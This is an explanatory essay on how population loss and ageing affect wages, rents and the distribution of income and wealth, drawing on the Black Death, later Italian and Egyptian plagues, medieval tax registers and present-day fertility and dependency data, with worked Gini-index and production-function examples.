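# Population ageing, scarce labour and inequality, from the Black Death to AI

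## The claim that population decline reduces inequality

Economists and historians have long linked the size of a population to how it divides its income and property. When a population shrinks but its land, buildings and tools remain, workers become harder to replace and may be able to claim a larger share of output. The standard historical case is the Black Death, the plague that reached Europe in 1347 and killed at least a third of its people within a few years. Wages rose afterwards in much of western Europe, and in some regions property became more evenly distributed. The idea has returned in discussions of countries whose populations are ageing or shrinking because people have fewer children.

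The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that mass death in plagues and the largest wars is one of the few forces that have ever substantially reduced inequality. The economists Charles Goodhart and Manoj Pradhan argue in *The Great Demographic Reversal* (2020) that ageing will reduce inequality within countries in the coming decades because workers will again be scarce.

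In both arguments, labour scarcity leads to levelling. Labour scarcity is a fall in the number of workers relative to land, capital or the demand for work, and levelling is a lasting fall in income or wealth inequality across a whole society. Whether scarcity leads to levelling depends partly on which kind of inequality one measures and partly on who is missing from the population.

### Measuring who gets what

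Income inequality is how unevenly yearly earnings, rents, profits and transfers such as pensions are spread across people, and wealth inequality is how unevenly their assets, net of debts, are spread. The same person can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, a young surgeon with student loans can have a high income and negative wealth, while a widow on a small pension may own a valuable house.

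Inequality of income or wealth is usually measured with the Gini index, which is 0 when all households have the same amount and close to 1 when one household has everything. For example, five households with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 have an average income of 40. If every household is paired with every household, including itself, the average gap between the two incomes is 32. The Gini index is this average gap divided by twice the average income, so here it is 32/80, or 0.40. If one household had all 200, the index would be 0.8, the maximum for five households. With millions of households, the maximum is practically 1.

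A plague can lower the Gini index without making anyone better off. If the household with an income of 10 dies out and nothing else changes, the index falls to 0.33 for the remaining four households.

A third measure, the labour share, is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners of capital and land. A rising labour share is only loosely connected to levelling, though people often treat it as a sign of levelling because owners tend to be richer than workers. In a hypothetical village of five households, A to D work and E lives off its property. A shortage of unskilled workers raises the two lowest wages from 10 to 15. Total output stays at 100, so profits fall from 40 to 30, and the yearly return on wealth falls from 4% to 3%. Meanwhile, C and D each sell assets worth 50 to E, perhaps to pay for a parent's care.

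| Household | Wage, before → after | Wealth, before → after | Total income, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 → 15 | 50 → 50 | 12 → 16.5 |
| B | 10 → 15 | 50 → 50 | 12 → 16.5 |
| C | 20 → 20 | 100 → 50 | 24 → 21.5 |
| D | 20 → 20 | 100 → 50 | 24 → 21.5 |
| E | none | 700 → 800 | 28 → 24 |

The labour share rises from 60% to 70%. The Gini index of wages among the four earners falls from 0.17 to 0.07, and that of total income falls from 0.18 to 0.08, but the Gini index of wealth rises from 0.54 to 0.60. A historian using property tax registers could therefore correctly conclude that inequality rose in this village, while an economist using payrolls could correctly conclude that it fell. If D had received all of the extra 10 in wages, the labour share would have risen just as much, but the Gini index of wages would have risen to 0.25.

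How far scarcity moves the labour share depends on the elasticity of substitution: how easily production can replace one input, such as labour, with another, such as machines, when their relative price changes. Write K for capital, L for labour, w for the wage and r for the return on capital. For small changes,

elasticity = (percentage change in K/L) ÷ (percentage change in w/r).

Suppose workers become scarcer, so that capital per worker rises by 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the wage rises by about 20% relative to the return on capital. This more than offsets the smaller number of workers, so the labour share rises. With an elasticity of 2, the relative wage rises by only 5% and the labour share falls. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the labour share stays the same. Wages rise in all three cases, provided the technology stays the same, but workers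 as a group gain relative to owners only in the first.

Researchers sometimes settle by assumption whether a shortage of workers changes labour's share of income. Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, simulate 17 world regions up to 2100 using a production function in which the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1. In their model, a shortage of workers therefore cannot change the labour share by itself. The share changes only when technology changes, for example when a region adopts more automated methods.

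### Three ways to lose people

A plague that kills at all ages removes workers, retired people, heirs and consumers in roughly equal proportion, but leaves the land and most buildings intact. If a third of the population dies, property per surviving worker rises by half almost at once. Survivors each inherit more, sometimes from several relatives in one season. Demand for goods also falls, so labour becomes much scarcer relative to land than relative to demand. Some capital decays, because herds and drainage ditches need people to look after them.

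War, by contrast, kills mostly young men, so the number of workers falls more than the number of consumers, and the number of retired people hardly changes. When parents outlive an heir, their property passes to the remaining siblings. The children the dead would have had are never born, so the shortage of workers recurs a generation later. War also tends to destroy capital, which works against any gain for the survivors, because workers are scarce only relative to the capital available to employ them.

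Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, used the Second World War to separate the effect of a smaller population from that of an older one. Civilian deaths mainly reduced a country's population without changing its age structure, whereas military deaths also raised the average age of the workforce. Across countries, higher total war deaths were associated with lower later output per working-age adult, and higher military deaths with higher output. Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that a shortage of young workers in particular pushes firms towards labour-saving technology, meaning technology that makes an additional worker less valuable to the employer as it improves. Physical destruction may account for part of the contrast, because civilians died in the greatest numbers where occupation and bombing also wrecked cities and industry. The comparison also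 uses average output, so it does not show who received the gain.

The third kind of change, a slow fall in births combined with longer lives, is under way now, and at first it does not make workers scarce. Fewer births mean fewer children to support, and the share of people of working age rises for some decades. Workers become scarce later, when large cohorts born under higher fertility retire and much smaller ones replace them at work, as described by the Economics Observatory, a British site where economists explain research. The old-age dependency ratio, the number of people of pension age for each person of working age, then rises. Retired people go on consuming and need more care, so demand falls less than the supply of workers. Heirs also become fewer and older. An only child may inherit both parents' entire estate, but at sixty rather than thirty.

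Survivors of a plague inherit the property of the dead, whereas an ageing society has to build up its capital by saving. In the usual reasoning, which Benzell and colleagues set out, people save while they work, so when the retired, who hold wealth, become numerous relative to workers, capital per worker rises. This raises wages and lowers returns on capital. Because people do not know when they will die, they also leave behind some savings they had meant to spend. But state pensions can undo the rise in capital per worker, because if governments tax the young heavily to pay the old, the young have less to save.

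Modern investors can also respond to scarce labour by building factories abroad, whereas a medieval lord could not move his fields. In Benzell and colleagues' simulations, an unusually low birth rate in one region therefore has little effect on wages there. For ageing to raise wages as the plague did, workers probably have to become scarce across much of the world economy at once.

### The present scale

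Acemoglu and colleagues, using United Nations data, report that births per 100 people worldwide fell from 3.78 in 1950 to 1.71 in 2025. The total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current rates, is less sensitive to the age of the population. A population with low child mortality needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace itself without migration. The Economics Observatory puts the world rate at around 2.25 in 2023, down from over five in the 1960s, and more than two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is below replacement level.

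In *One in four people globally live in a country whose population has...* (2024), the United Nations projects that world population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100. That fall would be the first sustained decline in world population since the fourteenth century. In late October 2026, the UN Population Division still listed the 2024 edition of its projections as the newest.

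The UN's population projections may be too high. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that humanity is already "likely below replacement fertility", in an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, according to Aris's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026). Part of their evidence is that 37 countries recently recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. This is a good reason to doubt the UN's projections for the next few years, but whether the population peaks in 2056 or in the 2080s depends on birth rates among women who are mostly not born yet.

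In the latest figures, births rose in South Korea but fell in Japan and China. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) reports the South Korean increase for that year, and Financial News (2026) reports a further 15.4% rise in the first half of 2026, with a fertility rate of 0.88 in the second quarter. Yearly rates can swing when couples marry and have children earlier or later, and 0.88 is still far below replacement. Japan's births fell to 671,236, the fewest since records began in 1899, according to Nippon.com's *Baby Decline*. The census count in the Statistics Bureau of Japan's *News Bulletin June 25, 2026* (2026) shows that the country's population shrank by 2.5% in five years, to 123.05 million. China's births fell from 9.54 million to 7.92 million in a single year, according to Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern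 era low in 2025* (2026). If China's fertility rate fell in proportion, it dropped from 1.1 in 2024 to roughly 0.9 in 2025.

Low fertility does not necessarily make a population fall. Italy had 355,000 births and 652,000 deaths in 2025, according to *Demographic Indicators* from Istat, its statistical office, but net immigration of 296,000 almost exactly offset the difference. The United States had 3,606,400 births, 1% fewer than the year before, according to the provisional count in CDC's *U.S. Births down 1% in 2025* (2026). Benzell and colleagues note that the UN still projects the American population to grow by 22% by 2100, because of immigration and longer lives.

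The table shows these countries' fertility rates and dependency ratios. The ratios for the first four come from the OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio*. The American fertility rate is the UN's figure for 2020–2025.

| Country | Children per woman | People aged 65+ per 100 aged 20–64 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 0.80 (2025) | 29 |
| Japan | 1.14 (2025) | 55 |
| China | 1.1 (2024) | 23 |
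| Italy | 1.14 (2025) | 42 |
| United States | 1.57 (2020–2025) | near the OECD average of 33 |

These ratios vary a little with the definition of working age. Italy has 42 people aged 65 and over per 100 aged 20 to 64, but the age shares in Istat's *Popolazione e società* (2026) give about 40 per 100 aged 15 to 64. South Korea and China have the lowest fertility but also the lowest dependency ratios, because their large cohorts are still at work. The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) projects that South Korea's ratio will rise by almost 50 points by 2050, while the average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, will rise from 33 to 52. Evidence on how an old workforce affects inequality therefore has to come mainly from Japan and Italy, and the effects in China and South Korea are still forecasts.

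Population decline today is also much slower than in a plague. China's population fell by 3.39 million in 2025, or about 0.24%. The cumulative fall could still be larger than in the Black Death. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven't slowed economic growth* (2026) cites a projection that China's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. But because that loss would be spread over three generations, firms, families and governments would have much more time to respond than medieval employers had.

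### From fewer people to the distribution of income and wealth

When there are fewer workers, each has better alternatives to their present employer or lord, so wages should rise at the expense of rents and profits, unless employers or the state resort to labour coercion, using force or law to make people work on terms they would otherwise refuse. Higher wages let poorer families buy land or houses, but the rich also have fewer heirs, who receive larger estates that inheritance law may divide or keep whole. An older population's savings can push down the return on capital, which hurts people who live off it but also tends to raise the price of the houses and shares that the wealthy already own. Higher wages also give firms a reason to automate. Machines may make the remaining workers more productive or take away the bargaining power they gained from scarcity, and AI extends that possibility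 to office and professional work that earlier machines could not do. As the electorate ages, its votes on pensions, property taxes and payroll taxes help decide how much of any wage gain workers keep.

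## Scarce workers, wages and rents after plagues

### A model with land and labour

The simplest model of a plague's effect on incomes describes an economy that makes its output Y from two inputs, land R and labour L:

Y = A R^a L^b, where a + b = 1.

A is the level of technology. The exponent a is the percentage by which output rises when land increases by 1%, and b is the corresponding percentage for labour. In *Epidemics, inequality and poverty in preindustrial and early industrial times*, the economic historian Guido Alfani applies this model to the years just after an epidemic. He holds technology constant because it changed so slowly before industrialisation.

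If lords compete for workers and tenants compete for land, a worker earns what one more worker adds to output, and an acre earns what one more acre adds. The wage is then w = bY/L and the rent is r = aY/R, so

r/w = (a/b)(L/R).

Technology cancels out, and the ratio of rents to wages depends only on the number of workers per acre.

Suppose a is 0.4, and 100 workers on 100 acres produce 100 sacks of grain. The wage is 0.6 sacks and the rent is 0.4 sacks per acre. A plague then kills half the workers. Output falls by less than half, to 66 sacks, because each survivor has twice as much land. The wage rises by 32%, to 0.79 sacks, and rent per acre falls by 34%, to 0.26 sacks, so the ratio of rent to wage halves. But the labour share stays at 60%, as the 50 survivors together earn 40 of the 66 sacks.

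Economic historians often use the ratio of rents to wages as a stand-in for income inequality, because land is much less evenly spread than the ability to work. This can mislead after a plague. If half the landlords die too and the other half inherit their land, each surviving landlord has twice the acreage at a rent 34% lower, and so 32% more income, the same gain as the workers. Everyone's income has risen in the same proportion, so the Gini index is unchanged. For incomes to become more equal in this model, landowners must not gain acres as fast as rents fall. An abbey that holds the same fields as before loses a third of its income, while its labourers gain a third.

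The fixed labour share is a consequence of the formula, which sets the elasticity of substitution between land and labour at 1. A more general version allows any constant elasticity s:

Y = A [a R^((s−1)/s) + b L^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1)).

The ratio of rent to wage is then (a/b)(L/R)^(1/s), and the ratio of all wages to all rents is

wL/rR = (b/a)(L/R)^((s−1)/s).

As with capital and labour, a loss of workers raises their share of output only if the elasticity is below 1. The table repeats the example, with half the workers dead, for three values of s.

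| Elasticity s | Wage | Rent per acre | Rent-wage ratio | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +56% | −61% | −75% | 60% → 75% |
| 1 | +32% | −34% | −50% | 60% → 60% |
| 2 | +17% | −18% | −29% | 60% → 51% |

England before industrialisation probably belongs near the top of the table. Wilde (2012), in *How Substitutable are Fixed Factors in Production*, estimated the elasticity from the timing of plague epidemics, which changed the number of workers largely independently of wages. His estimate for land and other fixed inputs is significantly below 1. This means land was a poor substitute for workers, so the survivors of a plague should have gained relative to landowners as a group. The direction of change in the rent-wage ratio depends less on the elasticity. Alfani reports that in a model of the Black Death in England by the economic historian Gregory Clark, the ratio falls sharply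 under all but the most unrealistic assumptions.

### Wages, rents and incomes after the Black Death

Wages did not rise everywhere at once. An English law held down money wages through most of the 1350s, and rural labourers' real wages (wages relative to prices) fell around Florence because basic goods had become so expensive, according to Conversable Economist's *Some Economics of the Black Death* (2022).

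*The Black Death and the origins of the ‘Great Divergence’ across Europe* (Pamuk, 2007) compares the daily wages of building workers in cities from London to Cairo, converted into silver and divided by an index of consumer prices. In most of the cities with data, real wages roughly doubled between the 1340s and the mid-fifteenth century. They peaked a little after the population reached its lowest point and fell again as it recovered. In many countries the gain was gone by the late sixteenth century.

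The model cannot easily explain a doubling of wages. The population of England and Wales fell from 5.75 million in 1300 to 3 million in 1400, according to the figures Pamuk uses. That is a fall of 48%, close to the loss in the worked example, where wages rise by only 56% even with an elasticity of 0.5. Part of the difference may come from who died, because Pamuk thinks the plague killed people of working age more than the young and the old. Survivors also had more animals, tools and buildings each, which the model leaves out. Builders in large cities were a small part of the workforce, and their daily wage does not show how many days they worked or what a farm labourer earned.

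Better technology probably does not explain the rise in wages, at least in England. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin*, estimate that English productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600, and that population swings caused by plague strongly affected real wages. Pamuk gives productivity a larger role. He notes that wages after 1450 fell more slowly in Antwerp, Amsterdam and London than in Florence and Valencia, and argues that changes in farming, trade and manufacturing in the age of the plague helped north-western workers keep more of their gains. Fochesato (2018), in *Origins of Europe’s north-south divide*, also finds a regional split. Real wages in Amsterdam, Antwerp, London and Oxford stopped moving with population before the Industrial Revolution. In the first decades after the plague, however, Fochesato's wage series rise more clearly in central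 and southern Europe than in the north-west.

Pay also became more equal among workers. The skill premium, the extra pay a mason or carpenter earned over an unskilled labourer, fell during the worst labour shortages, then fell further as lower interest rates made it cheaper to spend years learning a trade. Later trends in Italy are disputed. Pamuk finds that the Italian premium rose again in the sixteenth century as the population recovered, while it stayed low in the north-west. But Rota and Weisdorf (2020), in *Italy and the Little Divergence in Wages and Prices*, estimate that the Italian premium was around 50% throughout the early modern period, about the same as in London.

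Landowners lost income, as the model implies. Scheidel, whom Alfani quotes, reports that English landlords' incomes from land fell by 20 to 30% in the first half of the fifteenth century. This is not far from the 34% loss in the worked example, although it came two generations after the first outbreak. Many of the gentry lost social rank, while the great lords kept theirs on smaller revenues. Labourers, meanwhile, were buying things that only people of higher rank had owned before. A law of 1363 allowed all but the lowest manual workers to wear fur and limited only which animals' fur each rank could wear, from rabbit and cat upwards, but people ignored even these limits.

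A more direct measure for the poorest is the share of households that could not afford a "respectability basket", a year's supply of bread, beans, meat, cheese, eggs, beer or wine, soap, linen, candles, fuel and housing, at about 1,940 calories a day. Alfani reports for the Economics Observatory that this share fell in England from 41% in 1290 to 22% in 1381. The plague may not account for the whole fall, because 1290 is almost sixty years before it and famines were frequent in between. But the improvement lasted. The share was 24% in 1688, and it stayed below its 1290 level in every later year with an estimate, up to the early nineteenth century.

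Direct estimates give only weak support for the idea that English incomes became much more equal after the Black Death. Historians build these estimates from social tables, which list the number of households and the average income in each class of a society. One set of tables gives an income Gini index of about 0.33 for both 1290 and 1381. An older estimate of 0.367 for 1290 would imply that inequality fell, but this comparison combines tables from two different research teams. The 1381 table is also provisional, and social tables miss income differences within each class.

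Poverty can halve without any change in the Gini index. If all incomes rise by a third, many households cross a fixed poverty line, but the ratios between their incomes stay the same. This also happens in the basic model when surviving landlords inherit the land of the dead. The English evidence is therefore strong that the poor gained, but much weaker that inequality fell. Elsewhere, Alfani cites a decline in income inequality in the Flemish city of Bruges from the second half of the fourteenth century into the fifteenth. He regards such estimates as rare and tentative, and relies more on the wages of unskilled workers. He argues that when these wages rise after a mass death, they narrow the gap between the average income and the incomes of people who have only their labour to sell. Property records, which are much fuller, show a marked fall in wealth inequality in many places.

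### Cairo and Justinian's plague

The Black Death also struck Egypt, where Justinian's plague had arrived in 541 and kept returning for about two centuries. *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500* (Pamuk and Shatzmiller, 2014) compiles wages and prices from papyri, merchants' accounts, chronicles and the deeds of charitable foundations. The table uses its figures for unskilled workers in Cairo. The last column divides a year's wages, for 250 days of work, by the cost of a bare-bones basket for a family of four, which has far less meat and other expensive food than the respectability basket.

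| Year | Daily wage in kg of wheat | Family baskets per year's wages |
|---|---|---|
| 720 | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| 1060 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 1323 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| 1385 | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 1430 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

Between 1323 and 1385 the wage in Egypt rose by 27% measured in wheat and by 19% measured in baskets of goods. The plague had initially killed a quarter to a third of Egypt's people. For a loss of that size, the basic model with a = 0.4 gives a wage increase of 12 to 18%. The agreement is only limited evidence for the model, because Pamuk and Shatzmiller found only about a dozen wages of unskilled workers for the whole of the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries.

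By 1430 the gain had disappeared, although the population was still falling. The historian Stuart Borsch has suggested that this happened because Egyptian farming depended on canals and dykes that needed constant upkeep, and with too few people to maintain them, the land became less productive. In the model's terms, R fell along with L. Borsch concluded that real wages in the mid-fifteenth century were less than a third of their level before the plague. Pamuk accepts that wages fell in that century but thinks this figure overstates the fall, because it rests on the pay of custodians, doorkeepers and water carriers at a single foundation. He calculates that fifteenth-century wages were roughly at their pre-plague level. In Constantinople, by contrast, real wages at the end of the fourteenth century were up to twice their pre-plague level. That estimate also relies on few observations, but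 slave prices in Byzantine territory doubled over the same decades, as one would expect if labour had become more valuable.

The evidence for Justinian's plague is thinner. Pamuk and Shatzmiller's wage data begin in 720, almost two centuries after the first outbreak. For earlier wages they have only other scholars' estimates for Greek and Roman Egypt, which are much lower. Measuring wages in wheat also exaggerates the gain, because wheat was exceptionally cheap in the eighth century, probably in part because Constantinople, once a large buyer of Egyptian grain, had lost so many people. The wage of 720 was almost double that of 1060 when measured in wheat, but only about a fifth higher when measured in family baskets of goods.

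Comparing Egypt with Iraq strengthens the evidence that scarce labour raised wages. Both went through the same pandemic, but Iraq's population recovered sooner, largely because the new Islamic rulers encouraged people to move there from Arabia and elsewhere. In 760 an unskilled worker earned about 12.4 kg of wheat a day in Cairo, where workers were still scarce, and about 9.8 kg in Baghdad.

### Where wages did not rise

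Spain lost fewer people to the Black Death than most of western Europe, but its economic damage lasted longer. Before the plague it was a frontier economy. Christian kingdoms had recently conquered much of the land, people were scarce, and towns and trade were growing. More land per head was of little use to people who already had plenty, and the deaths reduced the population density that had supported the towns and their markets. Spanish income per head did not regain its earlier level until the late sixteenth century, and passed it for good only after 1820.

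Income inequality in Spain rose for about four decades after the plague, then fell from the late fourteenth century until around 1430. According to Alfani, both the ratio of rents to wages and the Williamson index, which is output per head divided by the wage, show the rise. Both measures are rough, though the Williamson index moved closely with the Gini index in Spain before 1950.

At least in the basic model, lower productivity alone cannot explain a rising rent-wage ratio, because productivity (A) cancels out of the ratio. Something must have hurt workers more than landowners. One possibility is a switch from crops to sheep, which need a lot of land and few workers. Pamuk describes such a shift across Europe after the plague, and it would have raised land's share of output. Employers may also have had the power to hold wages down.

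The scarcity argument fits northern Italy in the seventeenth century less well. The region was densely settled, and the plague of 1629–30 killed 30 to 35% of its people and 46% of Milan's, yet real wages in Milan did not rise. Nor did they rise in Valencia, where about a third of the population died in 1647–48, or in Rome after the plague of 1656–57.

Alfani and Percoco (2019), in *Plague and long‐term development*, use supply and demand to explain why wages can fail to rise after a plague. Deaths reduce the supply of workers, which alone would raise wages. But if the remaining workers also become less productive, employers want fewer of them at any given wage, so demand falls too. If supply and demand fall by similar amounts, the wage stays where it was. In the basic model, with a at 0.4, the death of 46% of workers would raise the wage by 28%, so productivity would have to fall by 22% to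 cancel the gain.

Alfani and Percoco give several reasons why productivity might have fallen so far. The plague killed skilled craftsmen, and without them workshops could not make the sophisticated goods that also employed unskilled workers. It also killed many of the merchants and manufacturers who organised urban production. Surviving investors moved their money from industry into land, and some production moved to the countryside, where guild rules did not apply. Meanwhile, Dutch and other northern producers were competing for Italy's textile markets. The Black Death had hit most of Europe about equally hard, but in the seventeenth century Italy's competitors largely escaped. All the English plagues of that century together killed the equivalent of 8 to 10% of the population of 1600, far less than northern Italy lost in a single epidemic.

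Good evidence supports some of this account, and the damage was probably real and lasting. Alfani and Percoco assembled plague death rates for 56 Italian cities and found that those hit hardest in 1629–30 followed a lower growth path afterwards. Rota and Weisdorf find that Italian regions began to decline economically at different times, corresponding to when plague struck them.

Alfani himself says that much of the rest remains hypothetical. No one has measured the fall in demand for labour directly. Its size is inferred from the wages it is supposed to explain, so any other cause of flat wages would fit the diagram equally well. The relative importance of the various causes is also unknown. The loss of skilled workers is the easiest to check, since a shortage of craftsmen should have raised their pay relative to labourers'. But the skill premium in Rota and Weisdorf's data stayed at around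 50%. Demand for craftsmen may have fallen as fast as their number, but that is one more assumption.

Other incomes may have changed even if wages were flat. In the basic model with the 22% fall in productivity, rent per acre falls by 46%, so a landlord who inherited nothing would still have become poorer relative to his labourers. Evidence on rents would help to settle whether this happened. Alfani treats rising real wages as a key requirement for a fall in income inequality, which is a reasonable rule of thumb but slightly too strong, since falling rents could also reduce inequality.

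### Why mortality must be high

An epidemic can kill tens of millions of people without making workers scarce. The influenza of 1918–19 killed 50 to 100 million people, or 2.5 to 5% of the world's population, according to Alfani's *Pandemics and inequality*. In the basic model, losing 2.5% of workers raises wages by 1%, and losing 5% raises them by about 2%. A recession or a bad harvest could easily outweigh an effect of that size.

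Influenza also had a direct effect that increased inequality. It infected perhaps a third of humanity, and in most Western countries only 2 to 3% of the infected died. The rest were ill for a time. Labourers who were too ill to work lost most of their income, while landlords who fell ill still collected rent. In Italy, the economists Sergio Galletta and Tommaso Giommoni found that the pandemic increased income inequality, partly because of this lost income and partly because it caused unemployment. In Sweden, for every person who died of influenza, four more people had to seek help at poorhouses.

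Output per head also moved in the opposite direction to the land-labour model, in which it rises when people die. *Pandemics & Inequality* (Alfani, 2021) summarises estimates that associate an influenza death rate of 2% with a 6% fall in a typical country's real output per head. The First World War makes all these effects difficult to isolate, although Sweden at least was neutral.

Covid-19 was much more like influenza than plague, because it infected a great many people but killed a small share of them. While it was still spreading, Alfani expected it to raise income inequality within countries, because low-paid workers were losing their jobs in lockdowns and people with high incomes could more easily work from home. He based this forecast on the 1918 influenza pandemic and the first months of the crisis, so it is not independent evidence of what pandemics do. We can be more confident that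 a disease that kills only a small share of workers cannot raise wages much by making workers scarce.

### Better pay or fewer poor people

A deadly enough plague can reduce poverty in two ways. Survivors may earn more, or the poor may die at a higher rate than everyone else, which need not make any survivor better off.

In England, the share of poor households fell from 41% to 22%. If half of all households had died out and wages had not changed, deaths alone could have caused this fall only if 73% of poor households had disappeared, against 34% of the others. Nothing suggests that the Black Death hit poor households that much harder. Skeletons from the period indicate that it killed frail people more often than healthy ones, but frailty depended much more on age than on wealth. Real wages also rose, so better pay probably explains most of the fall in poverty.

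From the fifteenth century onwards, plague increasingly became a disease of the poor. In London between 1560 and 1665, outbreaks usually began in the poorest parts of the city, and people in the richest parishes were less likely to die. In the Italian town of Nonantola in 1630, people who shared a home with many others ran a higher risk, and the poor lived in crowded houses. The authorities, who came to see the poor as carriers, made matters worse by expelling beggars and vagrants when plague threatened and confining others in places outside the walls where infection spread easily. A friar who worked in Genoa during the plague of 1656–57 thought that God sent such epidemics for the good government of the world, since there would otherwise be too many people to feed.

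The Republic of Venice, which lost about 40% of its people in 1630, is the best-documented case. Between 1600 and 1650 the share of households with no property fell from 3.9% to 2.3%. Among households with some property, the share whose wealth was below a quarter of the median fell from 19.4% to 11.6%. Alfani thinks it more likely that these shares fell because the poor had died than because they had inherited property or earned enough to buy it, since wages in northern Italy did not rise and the largest fortunes were legally protected from being split up.

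This explanation is plausible. If deaths alone explain the fall in propertyless households, about 65% of them must have disappeared, compared with 39% of the rest. Almost 20% of the members of Venice's Great Council died in the epidemic, half the rate for the Republic as a whole, so gaps of about this size between rich and poor did occur. The calculation assumes that households died out at the same rate as people and ignores anyone who moved in or out over the fifty years, so it shows only that the explanation is possible.

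The two mechanisms also differ in how long their effects last. Wages stay higher for as long as workers are scarce, which after the Black Death was a century or more. When an epidemic kills poor people without raising wages, the newcomers who replace them earn no more than the dead had, and poverty can soon return to its old level. Alfani suggests this may be why inequality fell only briefly after later epidemics.

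## How property spread after the Black Death and not after later plagues

### Measuring wealth from tax registers

Most of what historians know about inequality around the time of the Black Death comes from property tax records. Medieval governments rarely taxed income directly, but many towns in Italy, southern France, Spain and Germany listed what each household owned, mainly land and buildings, to work out its share of a tax. Historians use these lists to calculate Gini indexes of wealth.

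In the countryside around Florence the list was the *estimo*, which Alfani and Ammannati (2014) describe in *Economic inequality and poverty in the very long run*. Florence fixed a total for the whole territory, officers divided it among the communities, and each community divided its part among households according to their ability to pay. The figures therefore give relative rather than market values, which is enough for the Gini index because it depends only on proportions. In 1427 Florence introduced the *catasto*, which valued property at its yearly income divided by 7%. A field yielding 7 florins a year was valued at 100. The *catasto* left out the family's own home. In principle it covered household goods, credits and debts as well as real estate, but after the first round officials recorded little except real estate.

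Many registers omit households that owned nothing. If a share p of households have no property and the Gini index among the others is G, the index for everyone is

p + (1 − p)G.

On the Venetian mainland, p was usually 3 to 7%, so the omission hardly changes the index. At 5%, an index of 0.70 becomes 0.715. Elsewhere the omission matters much more. Cristoferi, in *Socio-economic inequalities during the conjuncture of the fourteenth century*, reports an index of 0.42 for land among Valencian peasants before about 1350, but 0.79 with landless farm workers included. The formula implies that almost two-thirds of the whole group were landless. The omission can even reverse the direction of change. When a landless family buys its first small field, it joins the register near the bottom, so the index among owners can rise while society becomes more equal.

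Many towns also exempted the clergy, and some exempted nobles. Village samples are small. Santa Maria Impruneta, near Florence, for example, had about 120 households before the plague and 82 in 1350. The biggest difficulty is that few early registers survive. Rioters destroyed the oldest ones for the Florentine countryside in 1343. Cristoferi knows of about fifty series of registers or similar records for all of Europe between 1250 and 1347, most of them incomplete. Only a few places have usable ones from both before and after the Black Death.

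### How mass death could spread property

Deaths alone do not make property more equal. Suppose that in a district of 1,000 households, the richest 100 own 55 acres each and the other 900 own 5 acres each. The Gini index is 0.45. A plague then wipes out half the households in each group, and the survivors inherit only from their own group. Now 50 households own 110 acres each and 450 own 10 acres each, and the index is still 0.45. Property becomes more equal only if land passes from the richer group to the poorer one.

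Alfani (2024), in *Inequality in history*, explains how property spread after the Black Death. Much of Europe practised partible inheritance, which divides an estate among several heirs rather than passing it to one. This broke large holdings into pieces that were easier to sell. Many heirs also had more land than they could work, because they had inherited unexpectedly or their household had shrunk, and hired labour had become expensive. Prices fell because so many people wanted to sell land and houses. Labourers, meanwhile, were earning more, and some bought property for the first time. The income from it could help pay for the next purchase. If each of the 50 rich households in the example sells 45 acres and each of the 450 others buys 5, the rich are left with 65 acres each and the others have 15. The index falls by half, to 0.225.

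Division among heirs may have spread property less than sales did. Partible inheritance broke up estates only when several heirs survived, and otherwise the plague could merge them. A father with three sons would leave a third of his land to each, but if two of the sons died in the same epidemic, the third got everything. In England, according to Scheidel, three-quarters of noble families had no heirs left within two generations.

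Registers of real estate also tend to exaggerate the effect of sales on inequality. A seller who received a fair price had coins instead of land, and officials seldom counted coins. Total wealth became more equal only if buyers got the land cheaply or paid for it out of savings they would not otherwise have had. Both are plausible after 1348, when land was cheap and wages were rising. In Germany, some peasants could take over abandoned farms without buying them, and some villages in Lower Saxony and Hesse at least doubled their land.

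### What happened to wealth after 1348

The best evidence that wealth became more equal comes from Tuscany. The table gives the inequality indexes Alfani reports for four places with registers from before and after the plague.

| Place | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prato | 0.703 (1325) | 0.487 (1356) | −31% |
| Santa Maria Impruneta | 0.556 (1330) | 0.357 (1350) | −36% |
| Toulouse | 0.752 (1335) | 0.606 (1398) | −19% |
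| Albi | 0.637 (1343) | 0.628 (1357) | −1% |

Prato and Impruneta could be exceptions, but another ten rural communities under Florentine rule all show a steep fall. Toulouse is weaker evidence, because fifty years passed between the plague and the later register. In Albi, where the registers are fourteen years apart, almost nothing changed.

In Mediterranean Spain, wealth became slightly less equal. Cristoferi reports that the index for Valencian peasants rose from 0.42 to 0.47, but that appears to cover only landowners. If the landless share fell from about 64% to below 60%, land became more evenly spread among peasants as a whole. The Catalan city of Tortosa is a stronger counterexample, because its figures include people without property. Wealth there was a little more concentrated in 1353 than in 1316, when the index was 0.720, though some of that increase may have come before the plague.

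Registers from German cities show what happened over the following century, but most begin after 1348 and so cannot show any immediate fall. These are some of the indexes that Alfani, Gierok and Schaff (2020) calculated in *Economic Inequality in Preindustrial Germany, ca. 1300*.

| City | Later 14th century | Early 15th century | Mid to late 15th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esslingen | 0.755 (1362) | 0.657 (1403) | 0.627 (1447) |
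| Munich | 0.747 (1369) | 0.659 (1401) | 0.605 (1462) |
| Frankfurt | 0.766 (1354) | 0.719 (1420) | 0.773 (1475) |
| Rostock | 0.426 (1378) | 0.486 (1409) | 0.566 (1454) |

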